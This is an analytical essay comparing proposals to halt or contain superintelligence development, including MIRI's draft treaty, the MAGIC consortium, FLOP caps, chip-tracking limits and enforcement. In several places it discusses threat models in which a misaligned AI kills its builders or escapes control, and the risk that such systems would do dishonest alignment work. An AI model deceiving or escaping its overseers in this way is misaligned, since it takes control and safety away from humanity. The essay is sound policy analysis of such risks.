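# What AI Halt and Nonproliferation Proposals Assume About the Threat

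## The proposals and the four things they assume

AI halt and nonproliferation proposals are plans to stop, slow or contain the development of very powerful AI. Most of them concern superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such a system, so anyone planning against it has to guess how much computing power it will take, how many countries or companies could build it, what would go wrong, and how quickly. If those guesses are wrong, the plan can be useless or needlessly harsh.

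Six proposals cover most of the range. The oldest, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposes that one international institution develop advanced AI and that everyone else be required to stop. A month later Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten, a policy he calls d/acc (defensive acceleration). His *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) added a temporary cut in the world's computing power as a fallback. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

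That November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty under which the US and China would lead a worldwide halt. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, centres on Plan A, a deal in which the same two countries audit each other's data centres and put off superintelligence until 2040. The sixth case is a pair of attempts to start in one country. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it needs one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September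 2026, would outlaw superintelligence.

### Training, compute and chips

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, consists mainly of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments, then usually adds rounds in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. No one specifies the resulting behaviour line by line. Misalignment is when an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scher and colleagues trace it to this training process, because no one can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in an unfamiliar situation.

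Nudging the weights takes arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and people measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per fragment of text, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many proposals set a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, submit to monitoring, or not start at all.

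Ordinary processors could do this sum, but far too slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that most of the operations can run in parallel, so developers use chips that perform huge numbers of them at once. These AI chips sacrifice performance on other kinds of calculation to gain speed, and CSET's *AI Chips* includes that trade-off in its definition. Because there are many models of chip, analysts convert them all into one unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and their real performance can be much lower.

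An H100 can theoretically perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If it achieves half that in practice, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 32 years, or a thousand of them twelve days. Developers can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, which matters for any rule that counts only chips. According to an estimate in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, about a third of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs.

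Many of the plans target chips, although algorithms and data matter too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons. Training at scale needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect it. Governments can deny someone a chip through export controls and licences, whereas a published algorithm is available to anyone who can read it. And computing operations can be counted. Another reason is that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of these chips (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

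But regulators want to control capability, and FLOP measure only one input to it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. If a given capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, it takes C/gᵗ after t years. Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models each year, even if nobody breaks it.

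### The four threat parameters

The guesses behind a plan fall under four headings.

The compute assumption covers how much computing power a dangerous AI needs and how easy that much is to detect. A city-sized data center is easy to find, but *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) says that once university-grade hardware is enough, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and no agreement between distrustful parties can work.

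Actors are the states, companies or groups that could build the AI system in question. Money, chips and expertise limit their number, which grows over time as whatever the leaders do today becomes cheaper for those behind them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that probably about 30 actors could gather enough compute for a state-of-the-art model. An actor that steals a finished model doesn't need the resources to train one.

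Intent is about where the danger comes from. It might come from a malicious user, such as a terrorist who gets an AI's help with a virus, or from a rival state that wants military dominance. It might come from even a careful developer, if the system turns out to be misaligned. Or the system might work as designed and its developer might use it to seize power. Scher and colleagues warn that one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence. Authors weigh these dangers very differently. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and points out that governments by default exempt their own militaries from the safety rules they pass.

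Speed means both how fast AI capabilities grow and how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. Speed determines the response window, which is the time between discovering a violation and the point when it is too late to respond. Even with excellent inspectors, a treaty is probably worthless if the response window is a week, because diplomats cannot do much in that time.

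### Halt and nonproliferation

People often confuse halts with nonproliferation, but the two differ mostly in what they are meant to do. A halt stops everyone from training more capable AI, including the most conscientious laboratory. Nonproliferation keeps a dangerous capability, or the means to build it, from spreading to more actors, but lets those who already have it continue. Weapons treaties show a similar difference, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as holders of nuclear weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention recognises no legitimate holders.

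If the danger is a terrorist using a model to design a virus, keeping the model away from terrorists is enough, and also stopping responsible companies gains little. But a misaligned model is dangerous even when its holder means well, so a policy that leaves a few trusted holders racing each other does not address that threat. The proposals mix nonproliferation and halts. Hendrycks and colleagues aim nonproliferation at terrorists and small pariah states, and leave the superpowers to deter one another. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose members would halt, and use nonproliferation, beginning with export controls, mainly against states that stay outside it. MAGIC would halt all developers except one.

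The proposals also differ in timing. A halt has to come before anyone trains the dangerous model. After that, Scher and colleagues argue, governments would have to police running AI as well as training it, which means more intrusive controls over far more computers. Nonproliferation can still help at that stage, but part of it becomes protecting the model's weights from theft.

### Reading the assumptions from a proposal

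Some authors state their assumptions. Hausenloy and colleagues write that their moratorium requires computing power to remain a strong proxy for how advanced a model is. Buterin supposes that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he calls his hardware pause a stopgap. The team behind Plan A published a supplement of assumptions, and in *Additional research for Plan A* they invite others to write scenarios that vary it.

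For other proposals, the reader has to infer the assumptions from the measures. Ansari does this for the European Union's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold makes sense only if regulators can measure training compute or trust the reports they receive, and if 10²⁵ FLOP separates riskier models from safer ones and will continue to do so. Under the bill by Sanders and Casar, a federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That helps only if officials can find such a system after someone has built it and can still switch it off.

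Two questions can identify assumptions of this kind in any proposal. At what value of a parameter would the proposal fail? At what value would a milder measure be enough? The proposal makes sense only if the true value lies between the two. For intent, the value is a source of danger rather than a number, so the questions become which source the proposal would fail to stop and which a milder measure could handle.

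This tests what has to be true for a plan to work, not what its authors believe. They may have settled for a weaker measure because no government would accept the stronger one. They may also be unsure and want insurance. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they set their limits low because of it. A cautious author needs only a fair chance that the truth lies in the range where the plan is both necessary and sufficient. But if that range is empty, caution does not justify the plan.

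Under a hypothetical rule, international inspectors visit every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, check the size of its training runs, and ignore everything smaller.

A site just under the limit, running at the half-speed assumed above, can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. It would pass the EU's 10²⁵ mark in twelve days. So the rule fails if a dangerous AI needs less than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or if a developer can train across several small sites linked by a network. If a dangerous AI needs a hundred times as much, a year-long run would take a million H100-equivalents. The world had a little over 15 million at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, enough to fill about fifteen sites of that size. Inspectors could then visit only those sites and ignore smaller ones. The compute assumption is that a dangerous AI needs between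 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That margin could disappear within a few years. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, a figure at the top of the range will drop below the bottom in just over four years. If it falls tenfold a year, the rule lasts two years. Better chips do not change the limit, which is set in H100-equivalents, but they make a site of that capacity smaller and easier to hide. About 4,300 TPUv7s already match 10,000 H100s. The frequency of inspections also depends on an assumption about how fast models can be trained. One of the million-chip sites could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days, so an inspector who visits monthly may arrive after the model is finished. A single census of data centres would work as well as a permanent inspectorate only if efficiency and chip sales barely changed.

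On actors, the rule works only if every state that could host a capable developer lets the inspectors in, and a single refusal or well-hidden site may defeat it. If the only capable developers were three companies in the same country, that country could license them under its own law without an international inspectorate.

The rule is weakest on intent. Inspectors who measure training runs will not notice a terrorist using an existing model or a thief copying its weights. They might well catch a rival state with a secret project. But a careful developer would show them everything, and they would find that the run matched its declared size even if the resulting system was misaligned or the developer planned to use it to take power. To prevent either, the rule would also need to cap what the inspected sites may train, and a low enough cap would make it a halt.

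## A global halt: MIRI's international agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025 would cap what anyone may train at a level low enough to stop the field from advancing. They define superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries that sign may not build one. They also may not do anything that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows which step would produce it.

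### The rules

The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data in advance, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. A lower cap of 10²³ would apply to post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it can forbid large changes to them.

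Companies were already training models above these limits in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap costs about a million dollars. One commenter on the post warned of resistance, because California's law SB 53 only counts a model as "frontier" above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

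Inspectors can enforce the cap only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into facilities it has declared to the other members. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them while inspectors watched. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

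Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans and can escalate to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or an air strike on a data centre. The same measures apply to countries that never signed. Members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. No one has to prove that a violator wanted superintelligence, because the agreement presumes that aim in any unauthorised run above the limits.

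The US and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP and chip limits but a 15-country council that decides by majority vote. A majority could order an inspection of a suspicious site in China or the US. Under the MIRI agreement, either country could veto an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own spies and the threat of force. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think that no agreement is viable without both countries and that fewer parties can change the rules faster.

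### Why it has to be global

The case for including everyone rests mainly on misalignment, which Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to prevent. According to the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else, so good intentions are little protection.

In a post about covert projects, MIRI says the agreement would probably be the wrong plan if international authorities could safely oversee the development of superintelligence. Worldwide enforcement of the kind of safety policies that companies write for themselves would then be better. MIRI thinks such oversight would be safer than the present race but would still leave an unacceptable chance of losing control. Scher and colleagues also doubt that better defences would be enough, because some AI-enabled attacks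 will probably be too cheap to defend against.

Nuclear nonproliferation has survived several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left and acquired them too. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence held by a non-member about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their agreement must not fail even once. They estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the US and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

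In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI says that a partial halt could make matters worse, because the most cautious developers would slow down while the reckless ones carried on. Researchers might emigrate to countries without restrictions, and member countries might secretly send forbidden work there. But MIRI also argues that the coalition could succeed without every country. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory they use. If the US, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out.

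Controlling chips worldwide therefore matters more than getting every country to join, but this makes sense only while building a dangerous AI takes a lot of chips. One reader asked MIRI how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building one, since a cartel has plenty of money and might attract researchers put out of work by the ban. MIRI replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people know how to build frontier models. Both answers would be much weaker if a few dozen chips and a published method were enough. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects this to take a country with little compute many years.

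### Timing and length

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to halt until AI systems look dangerous, because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Developers have scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute grows. But MIRI points out that nobody knows what level of error corresponds to, say, the ability to do AI research. The formulas also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both have been improving rapidly. So a developer may learn what a system can do only after training it, when it may be impossible to contain. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

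That is a good argument for setting a limit, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be. If nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, 10²⁴ FLOP may already be too much, and MIRI itself calls that number a gamble. A commenter on the post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to be dangerous. One H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day, so no limit on clusters would help. If the true figure were 10³⁰ FLOP, the world could safely allow far more capable models.

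Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce. Chips spread to more places every year, and Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably didn't exist in 2025 but might once states recognised the strategic value of AI. The agreement assumes that there will be little or no warning of dangerous capabilities. If signs of them appeared years in advance and inspectors could recognise those signs, waiting would be less burdensome and probably wiser.

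The halt might have to last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially. But experts disagree widely about how hard it is to prevent misalignment, and an agreement designed for decades can end early if the problem turns out to be easier. Leaders would also want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

Some researchers hope for a much shorter pause in which AI systems do the alignment research themselves. OpenAI once had a team working on this, and one of Anthropic's teams focuses on it now. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are riskier to build. Researchers would also have to get honest work out of systems that might be misaligned, before knowing how to align them. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work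 with much more caution than companies show now, but they would not rely on it.

### The research ban

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but include them because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only compute were capped. A month later, MIRI suggested that compute requirements might fall 60-fold a year, rather than threefold, for developers catching up with the frontier. At either rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

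A sudden jump would give less warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's neural networks, and they admit that their agreement would not be robust to that. They already saw early signs of a shift in OpenAI's o-series, models that improve their answers by doing more computation while answering.

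Restricting chips apparently would not be enough to stop this research. MIRI cites an early analysis of recent AI innovations, which found that researchers had developed about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took less than 10²² FLOP of experiments. The chip limits would therefore have blocked only about a third. They might work somewhat better in practice, because many ideas need a large test before anyone can trust them. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so anyone who tried a new algorithm at scale in a declared facility would risk discovery.

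The agreement restricts methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered hardware, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to forbid and which only to monitor. Research on medical diagnosis or drug discovery could continue if it didn't advance general abilities. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader, restricting any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

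Enforcement would rely on the small number of people who can do this research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work, and be based permanently in former AI laboratories. The US already stations two government inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

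MIRI guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. That is not nearly enough for a halt of decades. If the compute needed for a given capability now falls threefold a year, it would still fall tenfold about every six years. MIRI acknowledges that progress might have to slow further. It also hasn't yet precisely defined the forbidden research or settled how to verify the ban, which would become harder to police once AI systems could do the research themselves.

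### The sixteen-chip limit

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though production is growing so fast that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. They say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They don't trust voluntary registration either, because the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

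The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to fit the FLOP thresholds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²³ a year. The cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Their times fit the rule better, since the agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

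Anyone with half a million dollars could secretly train a 10²² FLOP model within a few weeks. The chip limit assumes that such a model is harmless, which Scher and colleagues say has been true so far. It also assumes that a secret project cannot wait the two to five years it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or that somebody will discover it first. Both assumptions could hold for now but fail later if algorithms improve, so the chip limit needs the research ban.

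The agreement also depends on small clusters being unable to train together. Sixty-three of them would contain about 1,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days if a developer could link them without losing efficiency. The agreement would count clusters that train together as one, but inspectors would have to detect that they were doing so. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent algorithms could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, and recommends chip tracking and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

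The number 16 is a judgement call. According to the notes to the draft treaty, it is twice what the book describes as clearly safe. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 leaves all the thresholds unchanged and compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit would be safer but would affect more people and be even harder to enforce.

Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 H100s to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy as well. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable allows two years to register the smallest clusters. MIRI admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor a limit of 16 H100s.

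MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the chip rules, and thinks this is probably tolerable. That many chips would be worrying if they were all in one place. According to the figures in Scher and colleagues' appendix, 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in 1.2 days and 300 times the cap in a year. The missing chips might well belong to many different owners, and some would break every year, but a government that hid them deliberately could keep them together. The chip rules are sufficient against such a project only if a dangerous AI needs considerably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If it needs less, stopping the project depends on whistleblowers, the research ban and the fear of getting caught.

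A government could also break the agreement openly. Because the chips would still exist, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in under three hours, whereas a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Building superintelligence would take longer than passing the cap, but nobody knows how much longer. Scher and colleagues concede that the breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach superintelligence, may be too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues are optimistic that inspectors and a credible threat of force would be enough. For that to work, other governments would need enough time to notice the violation, agree on what they are seeing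 and disable the site.

### Authoritarian abuse and political will

A government that knows where all the chips are, what every large cluster is running and where the leading researchers work could abuse that knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit this risk and suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give whoever controls it permanent power. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but someone who expects it in fifty years would have much less reason to accept the surveillance now.

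The lack of political will is a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In the July 2026 conference version, they still say that the will is missing and that the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. They add that advances in AI could make the plan less effective, so saying it would be sufficient if adopted today was a stronger claim in July 2026 than when they first made it.

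MIRI replies that many policies gain support suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests that the US and China could begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They could then notify each other of major training runs and negotiate binding limits later. MIRI also expects that leaders who understood the danger would accept very intrusive inspections and would destroy another country's AI infrastructure if necessary.

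Leaders would have to fear misalignment in particular, though. If they believed that a superintelligence would probably kill its own builders, they would have little reason to cheat, but if they mainly feared that a rival would control one, they might see a secret project as a sensible precaution. Scher and colleagues hope to win over people who don't worry about misalignment, since a halt would also reduce misuse, unemployment and instability between states. Such people may well sign, but they have less reason to comply when a rival seems to be cheating.

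A forum post by eva b proposes that a coalition of middle powers start without the superpowers. The coalition would adopt a verification system such as the one in MIRI's agreement and restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members to pressure other countries, eventually including the US and China, to join.

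## One permitted developer: the Multinational AGI Consortium

Two years before MIRI published its agreement, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a moratorium that would exempt one international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches humans at most intellectual work.

The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium calls for a single institution because it assumes that inspecting a finished model is too late. A system may improve rapidly during training, so someone has to watch the run as it happens and be able to abort it. The proposal concludes that all such training has to take place in one facility, and that governments must ban it everywhere else.

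### How the consortium would work

MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

A compute limit would make MAGIC exclusive by barring everyone else from training runs above a set size, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above a lower threshold would require audits and reporting. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to most AI developers, to refuse runs above the limit. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, this needs no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That seems too optimistic, because Google is both a cloud company and a leading AI developer, and a government with its own data centre doesn't need to rent chips. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues also propose a directory of chips, and export controls against countries that don't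 join or that break the rules.

The proposal limits compute partly because every kind of AI needs it, so the limit would still apply if a new design replaced today's. MAGIC would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

The safety work would begin with models as capable as the largest of the day (GPT-4 in 2023). Researchers would look for designs that people can understand and that have predictable limits. Once they had a provably safe system as good as existing ones, they would slowly make it more capable, and if they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate is cognitive emulation, which tries to make a system predictable by imitating human-like reasoning. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that such designs have little evidence behind them and that none could compete with an ordinary model that had more compute. This is a large part of their case for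 a monopoly, because customers in an open market would choose the more capable system over the safer one.

Safety research could weaken the compute limit. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, anyone who learned the method might apply it to a large one. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists in member countries.

MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep a secret this big. But Soviet spies in the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow. The Soviet Union still had to build an industry to produce plutonium,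 whereas someone who stole MAGIC's model would only need enough chips to run it.

Any country could join the consortium. Members would share the benefits, beginning with narrow scientific tools such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Most members would enforce the moratorium without taking part in the most sensitive research.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave out the proposal's political feasibility and the laws it would need. They imagine the US and a few other countries imposing national moratoria, which could grow into a treaty. They also don't say how members would vote, although someone would have to decide how to use the world's only advanced AI. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Manufacturers of those chemicals could switch to a substitute, but AI companies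 under MAGIC would have to give up their main product before anyone had invented a safe replacement.

### The compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) supplied some of the missing legal provisions a month later. Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who proposed MAGIC, drafted the treaty with Akash Wasil. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹. Developers working between the two thresholds would have to show their government that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use. Its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the thresholds, and would regularly rehearse stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use.

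The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP covers possession and use as well as training. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, would be illegal to own. The MIRI agreement would let people keep such models.

Scher and colleagues chose the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025, but by then it was a looser limit. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a model trained at the cap in 2025 would be as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while developers do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit ones, so the parties would have to agree on a conversion before they could enforce the cap.

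*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives several reasons for a compute cap of 10²⁴: GPT-4 was already scoring at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, some experts expected AGI within a few years, and the vast majority of AI development used far less compute. These reasons support a low cap but don't explain why it should be 10²⁴ in particular.

Miotti published two versions of this policy at almost the same time. *Taking control* exempts only MAGIC from the cap on training, and does so from the start. The draft treaty applies the cap to everyone and would set up negotiations for an international agency, which could lift the cap after finding compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Both versions require evidence of safety before their international institution develops powerful systems.

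### What the exemption assumes

MAGIC's scientists would be working towards the same kind of system that everyone else had to give up, but they would have no competitor to beat, much better security, and as much time as the moratorium could give them. So the proposal assumes that the danger depends largely on who builds the system and under what pressure. The draft treaty's introduction blames a race in which companies know their systems could be highly dangerous but cannot stop. In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that the cap would let MAGIC do its research without getting caught in that race.

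Having a single permitted developer makes sense only if preventing misalignment is too hard for companies in a race, because otherwise regulating them would be enough. It must also be easy enough for a careful institution to manage before the moratorium breaks down. Nobody knows whether the difficulty falls within that range. Better algorithms make the second condition harder to meet, because they reduce the compute an illegal developer needs and so shorten the time MAGIC has.

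The exemption is easier to justify if the main worry is that terrorists will get hold of a dangerous model, or that one country will use AI to dominate the rest. A single guarded laboratory under shared control would address much of either threat, provided the system does what its builders intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an international consortium would make superintelligence safe to build. On their book's website, they answer the question *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely?* by saying that nobody has the technical ability to do so. They compare such a project to a collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold however well they cooperated. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, security and a lack of competitors would not help, and the world would be no safer with MAGIC as the builder than with a company. Yudkowsky took the same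 position in March 2023, before anyone had proposed MAGIC, when he called in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* for a falling cap on training compute with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

The objection is right that an institution's legitimacy does not align its AI. But the alchemists' task was impossible, at least by chemistry, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI, starting by enhancing the intelligence of adult humans. If alignment can be solved, time and freedom from competition would help, and the disagreement is about how much.

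Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that institutions can give in to pressure to proceed. Even if MAGIC's rules let it refuse dangerous research, its managers would have to keep refusing for decades while their own scientists promised cures for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the disastrous attempt in 1986, and that NASA had postponed the Challenger launch three times in quick succession. In both cases another delay would have been embarrassing. They admit that they know less about bureaucracies than about AI. Two disasters are also weak evidence, since people rarely write about the launches that managers rightly kept postponing. But MAGIC would be unusually exposed to this pressure, because it would exist to build advanced AI and would have promised its members a share of the benefits.

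### An exemption nobody uses yet

Supporters of MAGIC can reply that it would be allowed to build advanced AI but not required to. Hausenloy and colleagues would have it stop whenever it couldn't prove a system safe. Miotti would let it develop powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. If that evidence never came, MAGIC would remain a research institute and the halt would in practice apply to everyone.

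This removes much of the disagreement. Any halt meant to be temporary needs someone to decide when it ends. Even the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers to AI development "not explicitly authorized" by its international agency, which suggests the agency could authorise some.

But this reply works only if MAGIC waits, and its founders wanted it to start experimenting at once on models as capable as the best then available. This was fairly low-risk when the best model was GPT-4. The best models at the end of 2026 are far more capable, so the same plan would now start much closer to whatever level is dangerous.

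It is also unclear what would count as proof. Miotti suggests borrowing from nuclear safety, where regulators set a numerical limit on risk and the builder has to show that a reactor stays below it. Nuclear engineers can estimate that risk from decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, and Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. The same agency would also do the research, judge the evidence and set the cap. A separate body with no laboratory would be a better judge, but neither the MAGIC proposal nor the draft treaty provides for one.

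*A Narrow Path*, a later plan from Miotti's organisation ControlAI, begins with a phase of national measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions to keep those measures in place come afterwards.

### A project led by democracies

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an international project with a quite different purpose in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and doesn't intend to pursue the work further.

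The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance to chipmaking, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

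Many of the safeguards are there to restrain the US. Half the computing power would be outside its territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could run the model alone. These measures would help if an American president tried to take over the project, but would do much less about a misaligned system that all the founders had agreed to run.

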